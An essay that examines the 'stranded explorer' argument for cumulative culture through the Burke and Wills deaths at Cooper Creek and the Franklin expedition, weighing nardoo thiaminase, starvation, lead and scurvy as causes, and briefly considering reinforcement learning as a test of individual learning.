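# Individual learners without cultural know-how: stranded explorers, the cultural ratchet and machines that learn by trial and error

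## What the stranded-explorer argument claims

The stranded-explorer argument is meant to explain how humans manage to live in almost every habitat on land, including many that do not suit their bodies. Its evidence is that explorers have repeatedly starved in places where local people lived well. Some students of human evolution conclude that people survive in a place mainly by learning from others what earlier generations found out there, and that no individual, however clever, could find it all out alone. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) gave the argument its standard form in *The cultural niche*. They asked readers to imagine being marooned in November on a beach on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and to consider whether they could work out for themselves how to live there.

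Winter temperatures on the island average between −25 °C and −35 °C, so the first need is warm clothing. The Central Inuit, among them the Netsilik of King William Island, made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed their clothing with sinew thread through needle holes narrower than the thread. They wintered on the sea ice in domed snow houses about three metres high, with a long entrance tunnel below the level of the main room to keep the heat in. They had no trees to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find a breathing hole under the snow, feel out the shape of the chamber beneath it with a curved piece of antler, and then stand motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down over the hole moved. To hunt caribou he needed a powerful bow, and the only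 materials available were driftwood, horn and antler. The Inuit made the bow short and recurved and lashed a web of sinew to its back, probably because no glue would hold in the damp and cold. Boyd and colleagues say this is a tiny fraction of what a person has to know there, and they don't think a reader stranded on the island could survive.

Their question depends on the distinction between individual and social learning. Individual learning is learning through one's own trial, error and reasoning, with no information from anyone else. Social learning is learning from what other people do, make or teach, and cultural know-how is what a person learns this way. The boundary is not sharp. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural learning*, point out that a young animal may follow its mother to food and then discover by itself how to extract it, which is individual learning even though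 the mother is present. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) treats most real learning as a hybrid of trial and error and social input, in varying amounts. Stranded explorers were also hybrid learners, because they arrived with a great deal of cultural know-how, though most of it was suited to other places.

Cumulative culture is know-how that improves from one generation to the next, and the cultural ratchet is the process that keeps the improvements. Tomasello and colleagues described the ratchet in 1993, noting that people already often used the name. Someone begins a practice, others acquire it fairly faithfully and modify it when a new need arises, and their children acquire the modified practice and may modify it again. The psychologists wrote that "each modification stays firmly in place in the group until further modifications are made".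 This requires somebody to invent something and everybody else to copy it well enough to preserve it. The three psychologists held that no other animal's learned behaviour shows anything like the ratchet, a claim that researchers still dispute.

The encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) describes a process of gradual improvement that yields traits "no single individual could invent alone". The description sets two conditions, gradual improvement and being beyond what one person could invent, and a skill might meet one without the other. A village could take ten generations to improve a tool that one patient person could have perfected in thirty years. If the second condition is part of the definition, then it is trivially true that no individual could invent the products of cumulative culture, and the real question is which skills belong in that class. Boyd and colleagues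 put the Arctic skills in it and offer the explorers as evidence.

### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

Boyd and colleagues were arguing against the "cognitive niche" account. According to Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the term in 1987. In their account, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has defences against being eaten. Over many generations, plants evolve poisons, prey evolve speed or armour, and the animals that eat them evolve countermeasures. Humans can reason about cause and effect to devise a trap or a way of removing a poison within a single lifetime, too quickly for the prey to evolve a response. Pinker's example is a Yanomamö armadillo hunt in the Amazon. The hunters had smoked the burrow and dug several holes without success. One of them then knotted the end of a vine,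 pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, so that his companions could hear through the ground where the animal lay.

Cosmides and Tooby (2001), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, explain the psychology behind this by separating dedicated intelligence, the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, the ability to solve new ones. A desert ant that walks straight home after wandering in search of food has dedicated intelligence, as does a rice cooker with a sensor. Humans have both kinds. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *The Hominid Entry into the Cognitive Niche*, give an example of improvisational intelligence: the !Kung San hunters of southern Africa tip their arrows with poison from a local beetle species that is toxic only as a larva. Evolution could not have built a mind for that particular beetle. The hunters treat it as an instance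 of something more general, and also keep track of the conditions under which a local fact stops being true.

Barrett and colleagues argue that improvisers rely on inborn specialised abilities and on other people, rather than on lone genius. They say that unguided improvisation "would suffer disastrously from combinatorial explosion", meaning that the possible combinations of actions multiply so fast that a blind search never gets through them. On their account, inborn abilities such as a sense of how solid objects behave steer the search away from useless combinations. Culture also plays a large part, because learning from others spreads the effort of a discovery over many people and generations. Without that saving, improvisation would not be worth the effort.

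Boyd and colleagues object to this view that culture helps by saving people the effort of learning for themselves. Suppose that the right behaviour for a place has benefit *b*, and that the effort of working it out reduces this benefit by *c*. An individual learner then nets *b* − *c*. An imitator avoids that effort but gets the right behaviour only with probability *p*, which falls as imitators multiply, because they increasingly copy other imitators whose information came from an earlier time or another place. Natural selection favours imitation until *pb* falls to *b* − *c*. Everyone then nets *b* − *c*, as they did before anybody imitated, so the spread of imitation has left the population no better adapted.

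Culture must therefore do more than save effort, and Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it might. People can learn selectively, trusting their own observation when the evidence is clear and copying when it is not. They can start from an already good design and make small improvements, which are easier to find than large ones. And they can copy whoever is most successful without knowing what makes that person successful. A defender of the cognitive niche could accept selective learning fairly easily, but would find it harder to accept copying the successful, because it can produce a good bow in a village where nobody understands how bows work.

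The two views therefore differ over how much the users of a technology understand. On the cognitive-niche view, some people have worked out why a tool is good and passed that understanding on, while on the cultural-niche view many users need not understand it at all. Boyd and colleagues report that pregnant women in Fijian communities avoid the same toxic fish but give different reasons for doing so. They also describe how the kayak keel developed. In 1824 the West Greenland hunter Jens Reimer wanted to steady his kayak so that he could fire a gun from it, and he fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European rudder. It was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their plates below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Fifty years of small changes then produced the modern keel. Much of the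 improvement came from accident and copying, although Reimer looks much like Pinker's improviser, since he knew what he wanted and tried a trailing line first. Derex concludes that experiments have shown improvement without understanding, but have not ruled out a role for understanding and leave open how far cumulative culture depends on it.

### The steps of the argument

The explorers enter as what Boyd and colleagues call a natural experiment, one that history has run many times. Set out in order, the reasoning is this:

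1. The stranded people were able, and they badly wanted to live.
2. They had time to learn. By the authors' count the crews of Sir John Franklin, whose ships stuck in the ice at King William Island in 1846, had two years.
3. The place could support people, because a local population was living there. The Netsilik have held that territory for almost a thousand years.
4. The strangers died or suffered terribly all the same, and those who survived often owed it to the hospitality of the locals.
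5. The strangers had the same native intelligence as the locals and lacked their know-how. Individual intelligence is therefore not enough to live in such a place, and people must get the rest from one another.

The third step is the most important because it compares two groups with the same kind of mind in the same place, only one of which can feed itself. Without that comparison, the story would show only that the land is harsh. The Norwegian Roald Amundsen makes the comparison even closer because he was also an outsider. He spent two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik how to dress and hunt.

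But the groups differed in more than know-how. Boyd and colleagues mention scurvy and possible lead poisoning among Franklin's men, so their failure is weak evidence about what healthy men could have worked out. The expeditions are also not a random sample. A party that improvised its way through a bad winter and came home makes a less dramatic story than one that vanished, so the famous cases may overstate how often strangers fail.

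The fifth step also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that cleverness alone doesn't explain how people live in the Arctic, which Barrett and colleagues could accept. The strong reading appears in the paper's abstract, which says that culture produces tools and practices "too complex for any single individual to invent during their lifetime". The failure of some dozens of sailors over two hungry years does not prove that nobody could succeed in a lifetime. Boyd and colleagues know that they need more evidence, and add a second kind of natural experiment, in which small isolated communities lost useful tools and did not reinvent them. Even so, the argument has to infer that no one could invent these things from the fact that these people did not, and whether that inference holds depends on what was stopping them.

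### Three readings of the limit

The 2011 paper contains three different answers to that, which its authors had no particular reason to separate.

One explanation for the lone learner's failure is that a single mind is too weak. Boyd and colleagues write that none of us is "nearly smart enough" to acquire everything that life in even one habitat requires. On this reading, the lone learner would still fail with more time and better evidence. But whether a mind is too weak depends on the task. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) concludes that social learning reliably takes hold only among agents of middling capacity, because poorly informed populations give cues too unreliable to copy and well-informed ones hardly need to copy. If that is right, a strong enough mind could do without culture.

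Another answer is that one life has too few trials, a trial being one complete attempt at a task. The discussion of bows suggests this. Small random changes to a tolerable bow improve it about half the time, while large changes rarely do, so a good bow comes from a long run of small steps. A person without culture starts from nothing and takes as many steps as a lifetime allows, and the improvements are lost when that person dies. Some skills allow very few trials. A man can whittle a new arrow in an evening, but if his first parka is bad enough, he dies that winter and cannot make a better one.

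The remaining possibility is that the learner lacks the right feedback. Boyd and colleagues note that a lucky hunter may connect the colour and texture of the ice with its safety on a windy day after a thaw, but that most hunters will never see the evidence they would need to do so. Joseph Henrich's example, which reappears in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it safe, but amounts of the poison too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. Someone who skips part of the process enjoys the meal and wrongly concludes that the missing step was unnecessary. Researchers on learning call the general problem credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later good or bad result. Intermediate feedback, a signal that a partial solution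 is on the right track before the whole task succeeds, makes it much easier. An Arctic traveller with bad boots has cold feet within the hour, but someone who eats poorly processed manioc gets no such early warning.

Franklin's men had ordinary human minds, a couple of winters and only the evidence they happened to come across on the ice, so their deaths fit all three readings equally well. To separate the readings, we would want a learner that has no culture to draw on but is free of some of the other handicaps.

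Reinforcement learning can produce such a learner. It trains a computer program by letting it act and strengthening whatever earns reward. In a board game, for example, the program picks each move according to probabilities determined by its current settings. At the end of the game it receives a number as reward, perhaps 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. (In some tasks rewards also arrive along the way.) A learning rule then adjusts the settings so that moves leading to a better result than expected become more probable and moves leading to a worse one become less probable. One game isn't enough to identify which of forty moves won it, but over very many games good moves lead to better results on average. Nobody has to show the program how to play. A mistake can kill an explorer, but the program can lose a million games and keep learning. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, regards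 this kind of learning from experience as the core of intelligence.

Suppose such a program gets no human examples and a vast number of trials. If lone learners fail because their minds are too weak, the extra trials should help little. The program should improve for a while and then level off below what a culture has reached, until someone builds a larger program. If the problem is too few trials, the program should rediscover by itself what took a people many generations, and perhaps go further, in any task where trials are quick and safe. It should do about as badly as the sailors did where each trial takes a real winter or risks a real body. If the problem is feedback, success should vary with the task. The program should do well where every attempt ends in a clear score, and poorly where success comes only after a long chain of unrewarded steps or where harm appears as slowly as it does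 in manioc poisoning.

These predictions can't be perfectly separated. Poor feedback raises the number of trials a learner needs, so a program stuck for lack of feedback may look like one that only needs to run longer. A program's success would also show only that some learner can do without culture, not that a marooned sailor could, because a program's capacity differs from a person's. Also, a program can attempt a seal hunt a million times only in a simulator, and whoever writes the simulator has to know a good deal about seals.

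## Burke and Wills on Cooper Creek, 1861

Franklin's men left almost nothing in writing about how they tried to feed themselves, but William John Wills kept a diary. Wills was second in command of the Victorian Exploring Expedition, which set out from Melbourne in 1860 under Robert O'Hara Burke to cross Australia from south to north. In the southern winter of 1861 he, Burke and a third man, John King, ran out of food on Cooper Creek, a string of waterholes in the inland desert. The Yandruwandha, an Aboriginal people of the creek, were living there on fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but Burke and Wills died and only King survived.

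Wills's manuscript, *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide*, survives, and his father printed a slightly different text of it in *A Successful Exploration through the Interior of Australia* (1863). King told his story to Alfred Howitt, the leader of the relief party, who wrote it down as *John King's Narrative* (1861). King also gave evidence to the Commission of Enquiry into the deaths. Its *Minutes of Evidence* are on Burke & Wills Web, an online archive of the expedition's papers. King told the commissioners that he had been weak in mind and body when he spoke to Howitt, and that they should rely on Wills's diary for the number of days.

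### Ten weeks on the creek

In December 1860 Burke left part of his expedition at a depot on the creek and made a dash for the Gulf of Carpentaria, on the north coast, with Wills, King and Charley Gray. They reached tidal water in February and started back with too little food. King told the Commission that for a month each man had a quarter of a pound of flour a day, ten sticks of dried meat and as much portulac, a leafy wild vegetable, as he cared to gather. Gray complained of headaches and pains in his legs and back, and then King had the same pains. Gray died in mid-April. The other three reached the depot on the evening of 21 April and found that the men there had left that day.

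The depot party had buried about 215 pounds of flour, oatmeal, sugar, rice and dried meat for them. Wills and King wanted to follow their old track back towards the Darling River. Burke preferred to head for a cattle station that he believed was within 150 miles, towards Mount Hopeless in South Australia, and on 23 April they set off slowly down the creek. Their condition improved quickly with the food. On 26 April Wills wrote that "the leg-tied feeling is now entirely gone", and he expected them all to be fit for anything within a week.

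Two days later one of their two camels sank in quicksand, and they had to shoot it. The channels they followed southwards ran out one after another in dry plains. By 6 May the second camel could hardly walk, the rations were shrinking, and Wills supposed that they would have to live for some months as the local people did. The next day he and Burke met some people fishing, who took them to their camp and fed them fish and nardoo bread until they could eat no more. When Wills went back on 8 May, they also gave him two fat rats baked in their skins.

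The men now tried to find nardoo for themselves. Wills went out on 10 May and reported that he couldn't find "a single tree of it". Nardoo is a small fern that grows close to the mud. He did find a large bean that the local people ate. He boiled and shelled it, thought it tasted like a French chestnut, and noted that it was plentiful nearly everywhere, but he never mentioned it again. Burke and King went to ask about nardoo on 11 May and found the camp empty, and several more days of searching turned up nobody. King says that on the earlier visit Burke and Wills couldn't explain by signs that they wanted to see the plant growing and were not just asking for more bread. On 17 May, as the three started on another attempt to reach Mount Hopeless, King saw what he took for clover on a flat, looked closer and recognised the seed. Wills thought they could now support themselves on the creek until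 help came.

Little of what they first knew about this food came from individual learning. Their hosts had taught them its name and that people ate it, and had given them a good idea of how the bread should taste. The men still had to find out where it grew and how to make the bread.

The march to Mount Hopeless failed for lack of water. On the way back the men boiled the nardoo whole because they had nothing to pound it with, and then found a pounding stone in an empty camp. Pounding was so slow that they mixed the pounded nardoo with an equal amount of their remaining flour. On 24 May Wills called nardoo their "staff of life" and complained about how long it took to collect.

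From 27 May to 6 June Wills was mostly away, walking to the depot and back to leave a note. On the first evening local people took him in and fed him. The next day he felt very unwell, which he blamed on constipation, and by 1 June he could hardly cross small gullies. He took one fish from some crows and found a second fish choking on a third. On 3 June a man he knew as Pitchery called him over and gave him a pile of cooked fish and nardoo cake, then a large bowl of raw nardoo flour mixed with water to a thin paste, which his hosts seemed to regard as a delicacy.

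On 4 June Wills returned to the camp to test whether the explorers could live with these people and to see, in his words, "what I could learn as to their ways and manners". This was a sensible plan for social learning, but the attempt lasted two days. His entry for 5 June is about rain and wind. By King's account, the hosts eventually signalled to Wills that he should go. When he pretended not to understand, they packed up and left, giving him a little nardoo to take with him.

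On 7 June the three explorers moved up the creek to join them and found them gone. All three men were very weak, though they had recently had plenty of fish. They settled in the best of the empty huts, beside a nardoo field, and lived there by gathering for the next three weeks. King and Wills collected the nardoo in bags and Burke pounded it, but by 10 June Wills was too weak to leave the hut. On 12 June he felt weaker in the legs "although the nardoo appears to be more thoroughly digested", and on 14 June Burke and King were unsteady on their legs too. On 15 June Wills resolved to eat less nardoo and chew tobacco, in the hope of "some change in the system". They finished the last of the camel meat that day.

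"I cannot understand this nardoo at all," Wills wrote on 20 June. It disagreed with him in every form. The men were eating four or five pounds of it a day between them, well over half a kilogram each, and had no other food. On 21 June he could barely crawl out of the hut and expected to live a fortnight at most. Three days later King, who was now gathering for all of them, said he couldn't keep it up.

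They agreed that Burke and King should look for the Yandruwandha, and King pounded eight days' supply of nardoo for Wills. Wills dated his last entry Friday 26 June in the manuscript, and his father printed it as 29 June, but that Friday was the 28th. His pulse was forty-eight and his arms and legs were nearly skin and bone. He wrote that he relished the nardoo and that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant" apart from the weakness. Burke became too weak to go on during the second day of the walk and died the next morning. When King got back to the hut, about a week after leaving it, he found Wills dead.

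### Nardoo and its enzyme

Nardoo grows on mudflats after rain in dense mats of clover-like leaves, and soon dies, leaving its spore cases on the dried mud. The cases, which Wills and King called seeds, are dark, very hard, shaped like flattened peas and at most five millimetres across, with a bitter yellowish powder inside. Philip Clarke, in a chapter reprinted in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), explains that desert people relied on them in droughts because they were plentiful on the ground when other food was scarce. Howitt called nardoo the "stand-by" of the Cooper Creek people. Pounding it was such heavy work that the Diyari, who lived in the same region, had a word meaning "always pounding" for the lament of women in a drought.

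Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). The body needs thiamine to get energy from starch and sugar, cannot make it, and stores only enough for a few weeks. Active thiaminase breaks down the thiamine in a meal, including thiamine from other foods, before the gut can absorb it. The eater notices nothing until the body's store runs low. Then the nerves and muscles begin to fail, usually in the legs first, and eventually the heart may fail too. This disease, beriberi, develops sooner on a diet of almost nothing but starch, because starch raises the body's need for thiamine.

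The usual explanation for how the Yandruwandha ate nardoo safely is that they prepared it differently. Clarke lists the steps as pounding, sluicing and baking into cakes, and says that the enzyme made this long process necessary. A botanical blog, *dispatches from fern frontier* (2006), attributes their safety to the water they mixed with the ground spore cases. *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, from the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, claims more cautiously that local processing neutralised part of the enzyme and that a varied diet supplied the vitamins.

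The eyewitness evidence for a protective step in preparing nardoo is thin. Clarke quotes Bancroft, who saw people prepare it at Annandale in south-west Queensland and published his account in 1894. They dropped a few grains at a time from the left hand onto a flat stone and smashed them with a stone held in the right. They mixed the flour with water, kneaded it into a dough and baked it in the ashes. Bancroft mentions no washing. Pitchery's bowl of paste contained plenty of water but was uncooked. The explorers used much the same method. They pounded and cleaned the spore cases, blew out the dust, and made bread and porridge. Neither Wills nor King describes any step that their hosts took and the explorers skipped. The claim that the explorers missed a vital step may well be true, but it is an inference from the fact that they sickened and the Yandruwandha did not.

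The difference in diet is much better documented. The waterholes were rich in fish, which the local people caught at night in fine plant-fibre nets staked across the water. They also ate rats, beans, grass seeds and the seeds of portulaca, whose leaves the explorers boiled. Wills saw much of this and ate some of the food as a guest. Diet may not be the whole explanation, though. Clarke writes that in bad seasons Aboriginal people relied almost exclusively on certain foods, and nardoo was a major food of bad seasons. If some of them did live through droughts on little else, their way of preparing it must have helped.

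### How firm the diagnosis is

Earl and McCleary argued for thiaminase poisoning in 1994. The plant certainly contains the enzyme, and the men ate large amounts of the plant for weeks while their legs weakened. The blog *dispatches from fern frontier* reports that nutritionists found a classic progression of beriberi in the journals, and that King suffered permanent nerve damage in both legs. The nerve damage would be the strongest evidence, since hunger alone seldom causes lasting harm to the nerves, but a blog is a weak source for it.

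Other evidence fits less well. King's legs and back hurt before he had eaten any nardoo, and so did Gray's. Both men had been walking hard on very short rations, and the survivors' recovery within days at the depot could mean that they had been hungry and tired. It could also mean that they were already short of thiamine, which oatmeal supplies, and so had little in reserve when they began eating nardoo. Wills had a pulse of forty-eight and ate with relish. Starvation slows the pulse, but the form of beriberi that attacks the heart usually quickens it, and people short of thiamine tend to lose their appetite.

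Wills may also have been starving in the ordinary sense. In his manuscript entry for 20 June, he wrote that he was passing enormous quantities of nardoo, which looked much as it had when he ate it. The printed version replaces this with a judgement that nardoo is indigestible and cannot sustain life by itself. If much of the flour passed through the men undigested, they could have eaten a pound and a half a day and still wasted away. The cold made matters worse. Burke had accidentally set fire to the hut that held their belongings while Wills was away, and by late June Wills was facing freezing nights in a shirt or two, a waistcoat and the remains of some flannel trousers. He blamed "the effects of the cold and starvation".

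Scurvy is a less likely cause. It killed men in the expedition's supply party, which never reached the creek, and Hermann Beckler, the party's doctor, told the Commission that it was the primary cause of every death in that group. But Burke's men had eaten portulac freely on the way back from the Gulf, and Wills picked some more on 31 May. Scurvy generally takes at least a couple of months to develop, and Wills did not mention sore gums or bleeding in his diary.

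State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* blames starvation together with a chronic loss of vitamin B1, and the evidence supports little more than that. The men were badly malnourished, and the enzyme thiaminase probably contributed to their illness, but nobody can now say how much of the harm it did because they were not examined while they were ill. The diagnosis also requires that enough of the enzyme survived their baking and boiling.

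The cause of death affects what the case can show. If the men simply starved, their problem was that they could not catch enough fish and game in the time they had. If nardoo was destroying their thiamine, their problem was that the feedback they got did not reveal what was harming them.

### Why the men could not find the cause

Wills was observant and was looking for an explanation. If the thiaminase diagnosis is right, what evidence could have led him to it?

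Nardoo seemed like good food at first because it filled the men up, they liked it, and a whole community around them was eating it. The harm came weeks later, by which time they had also marched, suffered from cold and run out of meat. Wills watched his digestion because he could observe it from day to day. On 12 June his digestion improved but his legs got worse, which was evidence against indigestion as the cause of his trouble. This did not suggest another cause, however, and eight days later he was still writing that the food would not agree with him.

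On 15 June Wills resolved to eat less nardoo, which was the best experiment available, since on this diagnosis his nardoo intake was the right thing to change. But it couldn't have worked, because a man short of thiamine must get more of the vitamin as well as eat less of the enzyme, and Wills had no other food to replace the nardoo. The last camel meat ran out the same day. If he had grown weaker after cutting down, he would naturally have blamed eating too little. He never says whether he carried out the plan.

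Comparing himself with others also misled Wills. King ate the same nardoo and was holding out "by far the best", so the fault seemed to lie in Wills's own constitution. Near the end he felt slightly better for a day or so and thought the nardoo was beginning to suit him. In his last entry he theorized that the food of the country lacked fat and sugar. This was a reasonable guess, since he had regained his strength in April on oatmeal and sugar. Scientists had not yet discovered vitamins, and he had no concept of a food that could feed him while depriving him of something he needed.

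The men also had little time to learn by trial and error. They tried nardoo boiled whole, mixed half and half with flour, as porridge and as bread. If each version took three weeks to show its effect, the six weeks between finding the plant and Wills's last entry were enough to test only two, provided nothing else changed in the meantime. A cleverer man in their situation would probably have done little better, but a man with a store of oatmeal and half a year to spare might have, because he could have stopped eating nardoo for a month and watched his legs recover.

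In other ways the case is a poor test of individual learning. The men were worn out before they began, and they were ill for much of the time. Fish were the obvious food, but they made little attempt to catch them. Wills's diary and King's narrative do not mention any of the three fishing in the creek before the deaths, and on 2 May they had traded fishhooks for a meal. Wills wrote on 11 May that he must devise some way of trapping birds and rats, but he describes no trap. They shot crows, though Wills found the birds too shy to be much use. Healthy men with a whole season ahead of them might have learned to live on fish without ever understanding nardoo.

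### The people who could have taught them

Clarke argues that Burke had given up the easiest way to get local knowledge. Earlier explorers had routinely travelled with Aboriginal companions, who found paths, water and food and negotiated safe passage through other people's country. By 1860 the practice was declining, perhaps because explorers put more trust in new instruments and weapons. Then Burke heard that a rival, John McDouall Stuart, was making good progress on a parallel route, and the scientific expedition became a race. Aboriginal guides took Burke as far as Bulloo, south-east of the creek. He went on without them, and no Aboriginal guide accompanied him to the Gulf.

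A guide from the Darling might not have known how to prepare nardoo. Clarke points out that guides were most expert in their own country, and that people outside the desert seem to have avoided eating the spore cases. But a guide could deal with strangers, which the explorers did badly. When he first set out for the Gulf, Wills described people on Cooper Creek who pressed the party to come to their camp and dance. He found them troublesome, said that only a threat to shoot would keep them away, and called them "mean-spirited and contemptible in every respect" (*The Burke and Wills Expedition*, Project Gutenberg Australia). Four months later he thought the people who brought him fish were the best behaved on the creek.

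The explorers' isolation was partly their own doing. King reported that while Wills was away in late May and early June, people came to fish near the camp and gave Burke and King fish on three days running. One of the visitors then ran off with an oilcloth, and Burke fired over his head. That night a large group came back with cooked fish. Burke knocked the nets of fish out of their hands and shouted to King to fire, and King did. King said Burke refused the fish because he feared that too much friendliness would keep the people always at the camp. Less than a month later, Burke set off to look for these people as his last hope.

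Two other members of the expedition had meanwhile survived with the help of an Aboriginal guide the expedition knew as Dick. Trooper Myles Lyons and the saddler Alexander McPherson left Menindee, on the Darling, in November 1860 with despatches for Burke. Their horses failed in waterless country, and according to an account on Burke & Wills Web, on 25 November they were too parched to speak and had gone sixty hours without food. Dick took them to local people at Torowoto, about 200 miles north of Menindee, and went back for help, walking for the last eight days because his horse was lame. Clarke writes that Dick also led the rescue, but Ludwig Becker, who drew Dick's portrait, reported in a letter of 25 December that Dick still could not walk and that another Aboriginal man had gone in his place.

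When Beckler reached the two men on 27 December, McPherson was searching the ground for nardoo and Lyons was baking it into cakes. They had lived on a small daily amount of the flour for at least two weeks, and probably not much more than four, eating it as cakes or porridge, as Wills did. They had presumably learned how to prepare it from the people at Torowoto. Their case is not good evidence of a safer recipe, because they ate nardoo for less time than Burke's men and, unlike them, had not spent the previous two months on starvation rations. They may have gone home before any harm could show.

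King survived the hardships that killed Burke and Wills. After burying Wills in sand, he followed the tracks of the Yandruwandha, who heard his gun, came to meet him and took him to their camp. After four days they signed to him to leave, as they had to Wills. He pretended not to understand, as Wills had, but when they moved on he followed them. He shot crows for them to share, and he washed and treated a sore on a woman's arm. After that, she and her husband gave him nardoo every night and morning and took him on fishing trips. When he showed the group where Burke lay, they wept and covered the body with bushes, and they were kinder to him from then on.

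King does not mention learning from the Yandruwandha how to prepare nardoo, though he must often have seen them do it. He survived because they fed him, not because he had acquired their know-how, and he was still with them when Howitt's party arrived in September. By then he had been eating nardoo on and off for about four months, with fish for the last two.

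## Franklin's crews and other stranded parties, including survivors

Nobody helped Sir John Franklin's men as the Yandruwandha helped John King. Boyd and colleagues present the Franklin case first. Franklin sailed from England on 19 May 1845 with two Royal Navy ships, *Erebus* and *Terror*, to complete a north-west passage to Asia. Five of the crew went home from Greenland, sick or in disgrace, and the other 129 went on. All of them died, so no survivor could be questioned, and the surgeons' journals have never been found.

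### How long Franklin's men had to learn

The crews spent their first winter at Beechey Island, where three men died. On 12 September 1846 the ice closed around both ships well to the south, off the north-west coast of King William Island, and they drifted with it for nineteen months. *Franklin expedition lead exposure* (Swanston, Varney and colleagues, 2018) reports that another 21 men died in that time, including Franklin. On 22 April 1848 the remaining 105, led by Captain Francis Crozier, left the ships and walked south along the shore towards the Back River on the mainland, probably hoping to reach a Hudson's Bay Company post.

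Boyd and colleagues say these men had two years to learn how to live on the island, but the crews spent most of that time on ships some 20 to 30 kilometres from its coast. The expedition had sailed with three years of food, nominally enough to last until May 1848, though deaths would have made it last longer and spoiled tins would have shortened it. A note the officers left on the island in May 1847 ended with "All well". While they still had food, the sailors had little reason to learn to hunt seals through the ice, and nobody knows whether any of them tried. Hunger probably forced them to learn only at the end, when they were already weak.

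How long they survived after that is disputed. Most of the skeletons lie within 80 kilometres of where the men came ashore, and historians used to conclude that the majority had died by the winter of 1848. Then in 2014 archaeologists found the wreck of *Erebus* far south of where the crews had left her. Millar, Bowman and colleagues point out in *The health of nine Royal Naval Arctic crews, 1848 to 1854* (2016) that this may support the historian David Woodman, who argues from Inuit testimony that some of the men went back aboard at least one ship and lived until 1850 or 1851. If he is right, a few sailors found something to eat for two or three years after their stores should have run out.

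### What killed them

For thirty years the favourite explanation was lead poisoning. The expedition carried 8,000 tins of meat and soup sealed with lead solder, and in the 1980s Owen Beattie's team measured 228 parts per million of lead in a skull bone from King William Island. Swanston and colleagues tested the idea by mapping lead in the microscopic structure of twelve bone samples from the crew. Bone renews itself throughout life, so tissue formed shortly before death can be compared with older tissue. If the tins had poisoned the men, those who reached King William Island should have taken up more lead than those who died in the first winter, and the newest bone should have held much more than the old. The lead was distributed similarly in both groups, and although the newest bone contained some, it showed no consistent sharp rise. The crew's bones also did not stand out from two samples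 from a naval cemetery in Antigua.

Although there were only two comparison samples, other researchers have measured up to about 250 parts per million of lead in bones from the same cemetery, so high lead seems to have been common in the navy of the time. *A Re-Analysis of the Supposed Role of Lead* (2014) used seven skeletons to estimate the lead burden across the whole crew and concluded that some men may have felt little or no effect while others suffered real harm. Lead may have made some of them slower or sicker, but it doesn't explain why they all died.

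Scurvy is harder to judge. *Scurvy as a factor in the loss of the 1845 Franklin expedition* (2012) reports that the skeletons show few signs of it and that the navy's precautions make it doubtful the disease was a problem before the men left the ships. Swanston and colleagues note that past scurvy becomes visible in bone when the patient gets vitamin C again and new bone forms, so men who only got worse may show no trace of it.

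To assess whether scurvy affected Franklin's crews, Millar and colleagues studied the surgeons' sick books of six ships that searched for him between 1848 and 1854, with similar provisions and in similar conditions. Scurvy appeared on every ship that spent more than two winters in the Arctic. The daily ounce of lemon juice held about 12 milligrams of vitamin C when fresh, barely above the 10 that a man at rest needs, and the navy then boiled it or diluted it with brandy and stored it for months. Hunting would have helped less than the surgeons believed. Raw caribou contains 1.4 milligrams per 100 grams and cooked caribou 0.9, so a man relying on it for his 10 milligrams would have to eat about 700 grams raw or more than a kilogram cooked every day. Even so, Millar and colleagues found no grounds for thinking that scurvy was significant when Franklin's crews came ashore, though it may well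 have become so on the march.

The evidence for starvation is the most direct. *A Critical Assessment of the Oral Condition of the Crew* (Taichman, Gross and MacEachern, 2017) reports that Inuit families saw some of the men dragging boats at Washington Bay, on the south-west coast. Other Inuit accounts describe starving men and corpses that the living had cut up for food. Researchers have since found marks of cannibalism on bones, including those of James Fitzjames, captain of *Erebus* (SciTechDaily, *DNA Solves a 166-Year-Old Mystery From the Doomed Franklin Expedition*, 2026). David Cooper, one of Swanston's co-authors, told a Canadian broadcaster that "what's remarkable is that they survived as long as they did" (Smithsonian Magazine, *Lead Poisoning Wasn't a Major Factor*).

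The high death rate among officers before the march remains odd. Nine of the 24 men who died in that period were officers, 39 per cent of all the officers aboard, compared with 6 per cent of officers on the search ships. Losses among the other ranks did not differ significantly from those on several search ships. Millar and colleagues suspect that the officers died in accidents while hunting and exploring. If this guess is right, the expedition was trying to get food from the land, and some of its officers died in the attempt.

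### What a winter there required

Central Inuit equipment is hard for a newcomer to reproduce, mainly because each item depends on others. Winter sealing requires a hunter to stand still for hours at −30 °C, which he can do only in the right clothes. His footwear had five layers, from fur-lined stockings to double-soled boots, with a double stitch to keep out water. The autumn caribou skins, whose air-filled hairs insulate better than seal or bear fur, needed repeated stretching, scraping and moistening before anyone could sew them. The harpoon, about a metre and a half long, had antler shafts, a detachable head on a line of braided sinew, and a spike of polar bear bone at the other end, so a sealer also needed materials from caribou and polar bears.

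Without seals there was no fat for the lamp, and so no light, no heat for cooking and, above all, no way to melt ice for drinking water. The ice had to be old sea ice, which loses its salt and can be recognised, with experience, by its colour and texture. Skins hung inside the snow house allowed the air to reach between 10 and 20 °C while the walls stayed near freezing. Even with all this knowledge, a man watching one breathing hole alone would often go hungry, because each seal keeps several open. The Inuit therefore hunted in teams and watched as many holes as they could.

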